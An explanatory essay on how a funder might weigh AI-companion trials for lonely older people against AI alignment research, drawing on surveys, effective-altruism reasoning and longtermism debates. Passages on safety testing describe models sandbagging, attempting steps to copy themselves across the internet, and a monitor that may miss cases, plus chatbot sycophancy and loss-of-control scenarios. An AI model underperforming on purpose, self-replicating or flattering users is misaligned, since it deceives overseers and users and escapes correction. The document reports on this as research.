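# AI for Wellbeing Now and AI Alignment: Companionship, Loneliness and the Choice of Priorities

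## What the two agendas are and what it means to prioritise one

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. The most popular ones now run on large language models, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from vast amounts of text. Many people talk to them for company or comfort as well as for help with work. Some researchers and donors think that using AI to improve people's lives today deserves money and attention in its own right. Others think that scarce resources should go first to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. They expect AI systems to become far more capable and fear that people could permanently lose control of them.

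A foundation with $2 million to spend over three years might have to choose between two proposals. One team wants to give an AI companion to several hundred isolated people over 75 and compare their loneliness after a year with that of similar people who get a weekly phone call from a volunteer. The other team wants to hire six researchers to study how to tell whether an AI system is concealing what it can do. To choose, the foundation would have to face most of the questions that divide the two camps: whether the companion works, how likely an AI catastrophe is, whether six researchers could do anything about it, and who else would pay.

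An AI companion here means any chatbot that someone uses for company, friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that. Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. It differs from social isolation, which is having few contacts. The difference would matter to the first team because some of the isolated people it recruits will have no loneliness for a companion to relieve.

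### Building benefits and preventing harms

The companionship trial is a near-term welfare application, a use of existing or imminent AI intended to improve the lives of people now alive. People often conflate such work with efforts to stop harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased hiring software or a chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal user. A funder can care about both, but they require different evidence. Developers of a welfare application have to show that it leaves users better off than if they had spent the time on something else. Preventing a harm requires evidence that the harm occurs and that the remedy reduces it, which someone could provide while believing that AI companions help nobody.

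The best-known public quarrel over AI priorities was about harms on both sides. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that more than 30,000 people signed the letter, and that another group of researchers objected that it gave speculative dangers attention that should have gone to harms the industry was already causing. By the paper's account, neither side was arguing for building something that would benefit lonely people, so arguments from that quarrel apply only partly here. For instance, the claim that companies must answer for the damage they do is a good reason to regulate a companion app, but it doesn't support funding the trial.

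### What alignment researchers fear and do

Developers train a chatbot rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust the numbers inside the model (often many billions of them) until its outputs score well on some measure, such as the ratings of people who compare answers. The outputs that score well may not be the ones people want. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, suggest that training on people's reactions to single conversations may help explain why current chatbots flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy.

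In today's chatbots, the results range from a nuisance to serious harm. The larger fear is about systems that act on their own and are more capable than the people who supervise them. If such a system had learned a goal that nobody intended, its supervisors might not notice during testing, and by the time they did, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for such dangers, describes the worst case as a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. The institute calls this possibility uncertain, and many experts take it seriously. It is an existential risk because it would be irreversible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

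Alignment researchers test training methods meant to give models the intended goals, look for ways to supervise work that people cannot check themselves, and study how models work internally. Others measure how close models are to having the abilities that would make a loss of control possible. The institute, for example, runs simplified tests of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did worst at the last steps, copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

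The institute also looks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, which is close to what the foundation's second applicants propose to study. Models could sandbag when researchers instructed them to. An automated search of more than 2,700 records from the institute's own test runs found no model that reasoned openly about sandbagging unprompted, though the institute acknowledges that its monitor could have missed cases. All of these results date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the results are a better guide to what the work involves than to how current models behave.

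People disagree about what alignment should aim at. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the problem as ensuring that AI systems always follow their users' instructions, even if the systems are more powerful than humans. Bristow and colleagues object that the word "alignment" obscures a choice between a person's goals, interests, values, and stated or revealed preferences. For example, an 80-year-old woman might tell her AI companion to keep talking past midnight when she had meant to ring her sister. Her instruction is clear, but it is much less clear whether a well-aligned system would obey it.

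### Who uses AI companions

The most reliable figures for Britain come from a survey that Kirk and colleagues ran in spring 2025, before starting a trial. Of 2,028 adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The researchers matched their sample to the census on age, gender and race, but they recruited through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in studies. Its members probably use software more than most people do, so the national share may well have been lower at the time.

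Most of this use does not involve products built for companionship. Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) describes the dedicated apps, such as Replika, Character.ai and Nomi, as artificial personas that often have a human-like avatar, an adjustable personality and a long memory. In the British survey, only 5% of the people who reported any companionship use had used an AI designed for it, while 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT (respondents could name several products). Kirk and colleagues also cite a total of hundreds of millions of users for the companion services, but this is not directly comparable with the 5%. The total is worldwide and cumulative, and it includes My AI, a chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, whereas the survey had a separate category for chatbots inside other apps.

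The line between AI assistants and companion apps is blurry. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) studied users of ChatGPT and Replika and found that people also used ChatGPT as a confidant and Replika as an assistant. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds the distinction meaningless for policy because the risks come from the underlying technology and design features, whatever the product's category. This is a good reason to define a companion by its use. It also means that a survey's result depends heavily on which uses the pollsters count.

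In an American poll from May 2026, the estimated share of people who use AI to ease loneliness varies by a factor of two, depending on which question is used. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts the share of companion users at 27% of adults who use the internet. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the poll, screened 4,031 adults to find 1,000 such users. A person qualified by having used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, one of which was amusement. Two-thirds of the group had used AI to entertain themselves, 20% had used it for companionship when they felt lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. That means about one internet-using adult in twenty had turned to AI when lonely. But 38% of the same group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone", which would make it one in ten.

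The habit is common among young people. The JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 people aged 9 to 17 in schools. According to KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), 90% had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one for schoolwork and also as a companion or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. This category is also broad, since it includes a pupil who asks for reassurance before a chemistry test.

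The foundation's proposed trial is for isolated people over 75, and older people are much less likely to use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) reports that 23% of Americans aged 65 and over ever use one, against 66% of those under 30. In the Elon poll, 14% of internet users over 65 counted as companion users. Among non-users of all ages in Pew's survey, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, while 29% gave not knowing how. A team that wants to help isolated people over 75 would therefore have to win over many who do not want a chatbot, and could not assume that a companion would affect them as it affects a 25-year-old who sought one out.

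### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The foundation can fund $2 million worth of work, and it needs to know how much difference that work would make on top of what others already do. This is the question of marginal priority, and it can have a different answer from the question of which problem is worse. Human extinction is worse than loneliness, but that doesn't settle the foundation's choice, because $2 million would not end either problem.

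Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where their money and time do the most good, popularised a way of breaking the question into three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how far extra effort moves it towards a solution. Neglectedness is how few resources it now receives, which matters because the first researchers in a field usually take up the most promising work and later ones have to take what remains. One can write the factors so that they multiply:

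good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, so the formula only restates the question of how much good a dollar does. It is useful because each factor is easier to estimate than the whole. Suppose that solving problem A would do 10,000 units of good, that A already receives $100 million a year, and that 1% more money would solve another 0.5% of it. Solving problem B would do only 1,000 units of good, B receives $1 million a year, and 1% more money would solve another 0.1% of it. A gift of $10,000 raises spending on A by 0.01%, solves 0.005% of the problem and does half a unit of good. The same gift raises spending on B by 1%, solves 0.1% of the problem and does one unit of good. The money does twice as much good when spent on B, although B is a tenth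 of the size and five times harder to make progress on. These figures are made up, and with different ones the gift could do far more good when spent on the larger problem.

For an existential risk, "solving 1% of the problem" means removing 1% of the probability. If the chance of catastrophe were 5%, that would bring it down to 4.95%. Nobody can observe such a change, which makes the tractability of alignment work hard to judge. A research group can publish a method that works in experiments without anyone knowing how much safer the world has become. The companionship team would learn within a year or so whether its participants were less lonely than the people who got phone calls.

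A figure for the whole field would mislead the foundation about how neglected either proposal is. It should instead compare its own grant with the most similar work that somebody else would fund anyway. Technology companies already spend heavily on chatbots that people use for company, so the foundation would add almost nothing to the supply of companions. But a company that sells a chatbot has little to gain from a careful comparison with a volunteer's phone call, since the study might show that the call works better. AI companies also employ alignment researchers, but a company can have reasons to avoid findings that would delay its products.

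The formula holds only for small changes, and it doesn't account for who is choosing. A geriatric nurse who asks where her next ten years would do the most good may rightly reach a different answer from a mathematician, even if they agree on every number.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Writers on AI commonly call the two agendas near-term and long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that people use these terms to draw at least four distinctions, and the timing of impacts is only one of them. The others are whether the capabilities in question belong to current systems or much more advanced ones, how certain and well understood an issue is, and how extreme the possible outcome is. Each distinction is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near-term on one scale and long-term on another.

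Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the resulting confusion with an exchange from 2016. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the most prominent proponent of the view that superhuman AI is an existential threat. Etzioni argued that it was no threat to humanity, and cited a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone read Etzioni and Bostrom as disagreeing about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet, which are two of the three factors above. The AI researcher Andrew Ng was also making a point about tractability when he joked in 2015 that worrying about advanced AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison is weaker now, because alignment researchers can run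 experiments on general-purpose systems that did not exist then.

The timing of the impacts is the least useful of the four guides for the foundation. Bristow and colleagues point out that failures of control may cause significant harm within a decade, if they have not already done so, and that many of the issues people label near-term will persist for the foreseeable future. Companionship could be one of them. If children who confide in chatbots grow up with different habits of friendship, a present technology will have effects that last half a century. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that researchers neglect this combination of current systems and distant consequences. Capabilities distinguish the proposals more clearly, because the companion already exists and the system that most worries the alignment team does not, though the gap narrows with each generation of models.

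Prunkl and Whittlestone see some tension between working on well-understood problems and working on those whose consequences could be most extreme, and they suggest that this may be a central cause of the split between the two communities. The alignment proposal is plainly more speculative than the companionship proposal, and plainly has more at stake. But the companionship proposal is less certain than it looks, because although millions of people use AI companions, it is not well established that they are better off for it. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks of near-daily conversations.

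Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect forecasts. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that people differ over whether they owe more to those alive today than to future generations, and over whether to help the worst off first. Bristow and colleagues find a similar difference of values between the two camps, as well as a factual disagreement about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. A trustee of the foundation who thinks she owes more to a lonely widow than to people not yet born could accept all the alignment team's figures and still vote for the trial.

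## The case for treating present wellbeing as a priority in its own right

The trustee who would vote for the companionship trial because of what she owes a lonely widow is relying on one part of a longer argument. Its parts are scattered among writers who want present wellbeing to have its own claim on money and attention. Put together, they come to this:

1. People alive now suffer in ways that AI systems already affect, for better or worse.
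2. Researchers can measure these effects within months, and developers can correct the bad ones about as quickly.
3. A few firms make the design choices, and those choices reach more than a billion users.
4. We owe something to identifiable people, whatever the far future holds.
5. Estimates of existential risk from AI are too uncertain to override what we owe them.

The conclusion is that the wellbeing of people alive now should get resources in its own right, not only what is left once alignment researchers have all the money they can use.

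The people who rely on this argument want different things. Some see AI as a way to comfort people whom nobody else is comforting. Others want governments and companies to deal with the harms AI is already doing. A third group ranks causes by how much happiness a dollar buys, and has so far shown little interest in AI companions.

### A benefit to capture

In early 2024, the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz argued in *In praise of empathic AI* that people can benefit from feeling understood even if the words come from a machine. The four had disagreed for years about whether empathy is a good thing. They consider how a chatbot's expressions of empathy affect the person who receives them, and leave aside whether it can really have empathy. Human empathy is genuine but takes effort. People tire of it, avoid giving it to strangers,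 favour their own ethnic or religious group, and bend rules for whoever they feel sorry for. ChatGPT did none of these things when the four tried prompts modelled on classic empathy experiments.

That is informal testing of one chatbot, and the other evidence doesn't include patients' reactions. Inzlicht and colleagues cite a study in which health professionals compared ChatGPT's replies to medical questions on an internet forum with verified physicians' replies and rated the chatbot's manner as better. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that the patients' own reactions matter more, and D'Cruz has since written that existing studies of AI empathy have important shortcomings.

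The four academics also describe how the benefit could become a harm, since someone who gets used to an AI's tireless sympathy may come to find a friend's more limited sympathy disappointing, and end up lonelier. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* makes this kind of worry its main argument, predicting that people will stop asking each other for empathy and stop giving it. The four academics conclude only that empathic AI deserves serious investigation. In *The Anti-Anti Approach*, Inzlicht (2024) describes their paper as more a defence against misguided critiques than a celebration of AI. Bloom has since worried about what people would lose if they never felt lonely.

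De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) are more confident in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, presenting companions as a possible large-scale solution because basic versions are free, need no trained volunteer, and can reach people who live far from others or have trouble leaving home. The idea came from Replika's chief executive and investors, who told them that customers used the app because they were lonely. In their experiments, companions relieved loneliness over a day and a week, about as much as talking to another person did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the other person was a stranger, and that human peers might offer something a companion can't, such as an introduction to their friends.

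### The reach of design choices

De Freitas and his team also supply the best evidence that design matters. They varied a chatbot's instructions, and Knowledge at Wharton summarises the results. A chatbot told to be useless had no effect on loneliness. One told to be helpful but not empathetic reduced it a little, and one that was also friendly and caring reduced it most. If changing the instructions can make this much difference, the people who write them for a popular chatbot may have more influence over strangers' moods than any charity does. An improvement too small for one user to notice could add up to a great deal of good, and a small mistake could add up to harm. A change that left 1% of a billion users lonelier would affect 10 million people.

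The figure of a billion users depends on counting general assistants such as ChatGPT, which De Freitas and colleagues exclude from their definition of a companion. They give 660 million users for XiaoIce, a Chinese companion, against 4 million active users for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. Nearly all of their total comes from XiaoIce, and its figure is not for active users. Counting general assistants is reasonable, since they accounted for most of the companionship use in the British survey. But most people open an assistant for other reasons, and a design that comforts a lonely user might irritate someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

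A design that works well for one user may also work poorly for another. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* describes a study of ChatGPT in which voice conversations reduced loneliness more than text did at low to moderate use, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. Heavy use was associated with more loneliness in both modes, and the researchers could not tell whether the use caused the loneliness or the loneliness caused the use.

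The argument from reach is also more useful to a company than to a foundation. A product manager can change what a billion people see, whereas a foundation can only fund a study and hope that the product manager or a regulator reads it.

### Harms that are already happening

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how AI affects people's rights, would rather rely on the regulator. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that future people matter and that long-term risks are real, but they reject reasoning that lets those risks crowd out all other concerns.

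They complain, in part, that many writers treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human, as inevitable. Planners who assume AGI will arrive stop asking which systems people want built, by whom and under what constraints, and ask only how to align the systems they expect.

Loi and colleagues also object to the argument that even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by the value of countless future generations, outweighs any benefit to people alive today. They answer that the 1% comes from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened, whereas anyone can check the probability that a coin lands heads by tossing it many times. They quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that AI existential risk has no reference class, a set of similar past events from which to work out a rate.

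I think this is right about the numbers, but it doesn't fully establish the fifth premise. An unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high, so distrusting a figure of 5% doesn't justify acting as if it were zero. Loi and colleagues do not say it is zero. They want strong safeguards for an uncertain future, and they argue that attention to present harms helps to build them. Violations of rights can weaken democracies, which may then fail to cooperate and so handle an existential threat badly. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they offer no estimate for it either.

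Their other reply appeals to rights, so it doesn't depend on probabilities. On a rights-based view, nobody may violate one person's basic rights, even if the total benefit to others is larger. If a company's chatbot manipulates lonely users into staying, the company must stop, however much alignment research its profits pay for. Loi and colleagues say the risk of emotional manipulation gets too little attention, partly because of the money spent on existential risk. The rights argument strongly supports regulation, but its support for the foundation's trial is much weaker. Giving the foundation's $2 million to the alignment team would not wrong the widow, because her right not to be manipulated doesn't give her a right to the money.

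### Causes ranked by measured happiness

The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation founded in 2019, wants donors to compare causes by their effects on how people say their lives are going. Its *2025 Annual Review* (2026) argues that donors and governments have had to rely on health, wealth and intuition as stand-ins for wellbeing. The institute's alternative is the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year. Its *Research Agenda and Context* (2021) states that the institute's work implicitly aims to help people living now or within roughly the next 100 years.

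The institute's founder has defended this focus against the view that shaping the far future is a key moral priority. In the book review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) responds to MacAskill's comparison of distance in time to distance in space. MacAskill argues that a child on another continent matters, so a child born in a thousand years must matter too. Plant replies that the child on another continent exists, while most people of the far future are hypothetical because whether they will ever exist depends on what we do now. A policy adopted today might mean that Bob is born and Angela is not. Even if Bob has a happy life, Plant argues, the policy has not made life better for him or worse for Angela than it would otherwise have been. Plant admits that philosophers disagree sharply about this, but he objects to treating the opposite view as common sense.

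Plant's argument is a weaker reason to put present wellbeing ahead of AI risk than it seems, because a catastrophe in 20 years would kill people who are alive today, including many whom a donor could name. Plant himself wrote that after GPT-4 appeared, AGI seemed "a very present concern". *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* values a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse at 7,000 lives, which very effective charities could save for about $30 million. That figure is 7 billion people divided by a million, so it doesn't count anyone unborn. The author doubts that anyone can reliably calculate chances that small, so the comparison remains uncertain. A duty to identifiable people can answer an argument based on trillions of future lives, but it can't settle whether AI endangers those same people.

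The institute's method also does not clearly favour companionship. Its top charities in 2025 were StrongMinds and Friendship Bench, which both work on mental health, and it also recommended charities that deal with lead and malnutrition. *HLI's Research Agenda for 2026 and 2025 Recap* (McGuire, 2026) lists planned reports on violence against women and girls and on pain relief, but no project on loneliness or AI. A trustee persuaded by the institute might well turn down both of the foundation's applicants and send the money abroad.

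### Where they disagree

Suppose an AI companion makes most of its users slightly happier and leaves a few badly dependent on it. Inzlicht and colleagues would presumably want to study the design and keep the part that helps. The Happier Lives Institute would add up the gains and losses and ask whether the same money would have done more good if spent on psychotherapy. Loi and colleagues would want to know whether the company had manipulated the dependent users, and if it had, they wouldn't accept a favourable total as an excuse.

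The last two positions are hard to combine. The institute belongs to the effective altruism tradition, and its habit of turning moral questions into calculations is much of what AlgorithmWatch objects to. Both think people alive today should not have to wait for the sake of the far future, but the institute wants better measurement, while AlgorithmWatch wants limits on what measurement can justify. The enthusiasts for empathic AI share some ground with AlgorithmWatch, since they think it dishonest to let users believe that a person is comforting them. However, they want designers to improve these systems, while AlgorithmWatch concentrates on holding companies to account.

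### Some of the money or most of it

Plant's objection to longtermism applies equally well to the wellbeing argument. The argument in the book he reviews is that future people count, that there could be many of them, and that we can make their lives better. Plant points out that one could say the same of philosophers, and it would not follow that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. Similarly, the fact that lonely people suffer and could be helped shows that they deserve some help, but not how much.

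"A priority in its own right" could mean that present wellbeing should get some of the resources however strong the case for alignment is, or that it should get most of them. A common method for deciding under moral uncertainty would often give it nothing. The method multiplies the value each plausible moral theory assigns to an option by one's confidence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the trustee is 99% confident that only living people count, and on that view the trial is worth 100 units and the alignment grant 10. She is 1% confident in a view that also counts future people, on which the trial is still worth 100 but the grant is worth a million. The grant's total is then about 10,010 and the trial's is 100, so she would have to give everything to the grant, even though her favoured theory ranks it second. These numbers are invented,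 but the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* finds that the method tends towards this "fanatical" result.

The alternative is to split the money. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant start from the intuition that someone with x% confidence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources as it recommends. They note that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, divides billions of dollars roughly this way. If the trustee were 60% confident that people alive today come first, she would give $1.2 million to the trial and $800,000 to alignment.

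Kaczmarek and colleagues don't think the rule works everywhere. It gives no advice when the options can't be divided, and $1.2 million might buy a trial too small to show anything. It can also be reckless, since two half-measures may together be worse than either option alone. They therefore prefer to imagine that each theory has a representative who bargains with the others. They suggest that in a series of decisions, a representative should have more say in those where the stakes are higher according to its theory. That could help the alignment team, because a representative of future people might give up the foundation's entire budget for local arts in return for most of its budget for AI.

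This gives people who prioritize present wellbeing a good reply to anyone who says that preventing a large enough catastrophe must take every dollar. However, it supports giving present wellbeing a share of the money, not a majority. It also addresses only uncertainty about values. If two trustees care about the same people and disagree only about whether AI will escape control, they need better evidence, and splitting the grant by moral theory won't help them. According to *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023), the standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks in a small set of choices, so it doesn't by itself show how much of the world's money should go to those risks either.

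### What measurability proves

A funder who favours projects with quick results may just be choosing what is easy to study. Being able to measure an effect makes a problem more tractable, but it doesn't show how large the problem is.

Proponents reply that measurement also corrects mistakes about which problems are important. The Happier Lives Institute argues that people judging what makes a life go well pay too much attention to wealth and physical health, which they can see, and too little to emotional and social life. Loneliness may have seemed a minor problem because few funders were measuring it. De Freitas and his team report a related mistake among individuals, who underestimated how much a chatbot would reduce their loneliness. Quick results can also count against a favoured project. The British trial found no discernible benefit within a month, soon enough for funders to change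 their plans.

This is a good reply when the choice is between loneliness and malaria, because researchers can ask people in both groups how their lives are going. It doesn't help when the choice is between loneliness and AI alignment, because nobody can survey the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A ranking that counts only measured happiness will leave out that catastrophe, however likely it is.

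Even for loneliness, "within months" is too optimistic. Most studies rely on self-reports, and people may say what they think the researchers want to hear. McGuire is seeking funding for a trial to measure how much this distorts the data that mental health charities collect. He also plans to study whether priorities change when researchers ask about happiness instead of life satisfaction. The priority given to AI companions might well change, since a pleasant chat every evening could make someone happier during the chat without making her more satisfied with her life.

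The most important effects may also be slow to appear. Stefano Puntoni, one of De Freitas's co-authors, told Knowledge at Wharton that people could become so comfortable with these tools that they stop looking for company elsewhere. A week of daily conversations would be too short to reveal that. The foundation's year-long trial might detect early signs of it if the team asked participants how often they still called their friends.

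## The case for putting alignment first

The alignment team could make its case to the foundation without mentioning the far future. More than 8 billion people are alive now, and even a small chance that an AI system kills all of them is a very large expected harm. Many supporters add a second argument, that such a catastrophe would also prevent future generations from existing. Critics often attack this second argument as though the first depended on it.

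### Counting only people now alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Their calculation uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), one of the main texts on existential risk. Ord gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance that an existential catastrophe follows if it does, which makes 10% overall. He puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 3% and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%.

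Together these come to about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five out of every nine people, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for a little over half of the total risk. Its share amounts to about 50 million expected deaths worldwide per decade, though the actual number would be either zero or several billion.

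Shulman and Thornley call the estimates for AI the most speculative of the three. They mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, but warn that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the wording changed slightly. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, since the most dangerous systems may be more than a decade away. Still, if a sceptic cut the figure for AI by a factor of ten, it would be 5 million expected deaths per decade.

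The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the burden of proof should fall on the sceptic, because the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a standard closer to that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

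Price's principle explains why AI risk deserves attention, but not how much money it should get. He sees no reason to care about long-term risks instead of short-term ones, and thinks responsible regulation has to deal with both.

### Adding future generations

Bostrom, whom Etzioni was answering in 2016, takes the second argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war would also end human history. Most people think the reverse. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom estimates that 10 million billion (10^16) people could still be born if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at a time.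 By that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger version, on which effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. One objection is that the effects of most actions fade, or become impossible to predict, within a century. Greaves and MacAskill accept this for many decisions, but reply that some states of the world, most clearly extinction, last for an extremely long time once reached. If we can change the chance of ending up in such a state, the effect will not fade.

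They then assume that there is at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If 10^14 people are still to come, their most cautious figure, every $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives. On their main estimate of 10^24 future beings, it would do as much good as saving a trillion lives. For comparison, they calculate that $100 spent on malaria bednets saves 0.025 lives.

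Under the same assumptions, the case is much weaker if only people alive today count. Spending $1 billion would then save about 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, whereas bednets save a life for about $4,000. If the risk is 5%, the researchers' median, instead of 0.1%, the cost falls to $250 per life. So to justify the spending, a funder who counts only the living needs a substantial risk and some confidence that research can reduce it, while a longtermist needs very little of either.

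This tolerance for small probabilities also makes people suspicious of the longtermist version. The philosopher David Thorstad has written a series of posts, beginning with Bostrom's 10^16 lives, on how such estimates get inflated. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he disputes the size of the benefit, which depends on how long humanity would last if it got through this century. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every century. Humanity could then expect to survive for about ten centuries, and at Bostrom's billion people at a time, that means about 10 billion future lives instead of 10 million billion. Bostrom's reduction in extinction risk of one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth roughly 100 lives instead of 100 million.

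The reply is that the risk will fall once humanity gets through a dangerous period. Bostrom gives three reasons to expect this. Self-sustaining space colonies would protect against any disaster on a single planet, fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and superintelligent AI could advise people. These are reasonable grounds for hope, but all three assume that advanced technology has gone well. Someone who expects one danger after another should value survival this century much less than Bostrom does.

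Shulman and Thornley raise a different objection to the longtermist argument. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive for minuscule reductions in existential risk, and voters would never accept that. They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and believe it would reduce the risk by almost as much. A private foundation doesn't need voters' consent, but a trustee might still hesitate to accept an argument that implies defunding every other cause.

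### What survives a person-affecting view

On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. People who never come into existence are not worse off for it, so their absence is not part of what makes extinction bad. Plant's example of Bob and Angela relies on this idea.

The argument from people now alive still holds on this view, because being killed is worse for each of them. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the longtermist case about extinction may not hold. They think that part of the case for work on AI does, because a catastrophe need not cause extinction. An AI system, or a dictator using one, might take control of a large population and keep it in bad conditions for as long as civilisation lasted. Preventing that would improve the lives of people who were going to exist in any case.

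This wouldn't persuade everyone, because the people in the better future might not be the ones who would have suffered in the worse one, as with Bob and Angela. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that a "narrow" person-affecting view treats two such futures as incomparable, and they reject it as implausible for that reason. But Plant's example points towards the narrow view, and someone who shares it would have to rely on the argument from the living instead.

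Bostrom has since shown that concern for the living can also support building advanced AI quickly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching immediately lengthens the average life whenever

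(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would drop to about 33%. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, some delay is often worthwhile, but typically less than ten years.

This counts against a very long pause, but not against alignment research. On the same assumptions, each percentage point that researchers took off the risk would add 14 years to everyone's expected life. In an online discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and counts his own chance of reaching 65 among the things at stake.

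A trustee could also reject this adding up of lives and years and still care about extinction. In his earlier paper, Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project that includes science, the arts and our hopes for our grandchildren. Bostrom adds that we may have a duty to hand on what earlier generations left us. These are reasons to prevent a catastrophe, but they don't establish how many lonely people it would be right to neglect in order to do so.

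### Mistakes, markets and waiting

Alignment researchers also argue that their work has to come first because nobody could correct a failure afterwards. If a companion app makes its users lonelier, researchers can find out, and the company or a regulator can change it. Some of the harm, such as a suicide, will be permanent, but other people can still learn from it. Price argues more generally that we can't learn about novel risks by trial and error and write our checklists accordingly. This is a strong reason to prepare before dangerous systems exist. It also makes the research harder, since nobody can be sure that a method tested on today's models will work on dangerous ones.

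Another argument for putting alignment first is that customers have less reason to pay for it than for companionship. People already buy companionship because they benefit from their own conversations. A discovery that made every future AI system easier to control would benefit everyone, including people who had paid nothing, so no individual has much reason to fund it. Shulman and Thornley add that competing companies and countries may cut corners, and that those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. On this argument, a charity should fund alignment research and leave companionship to the market.

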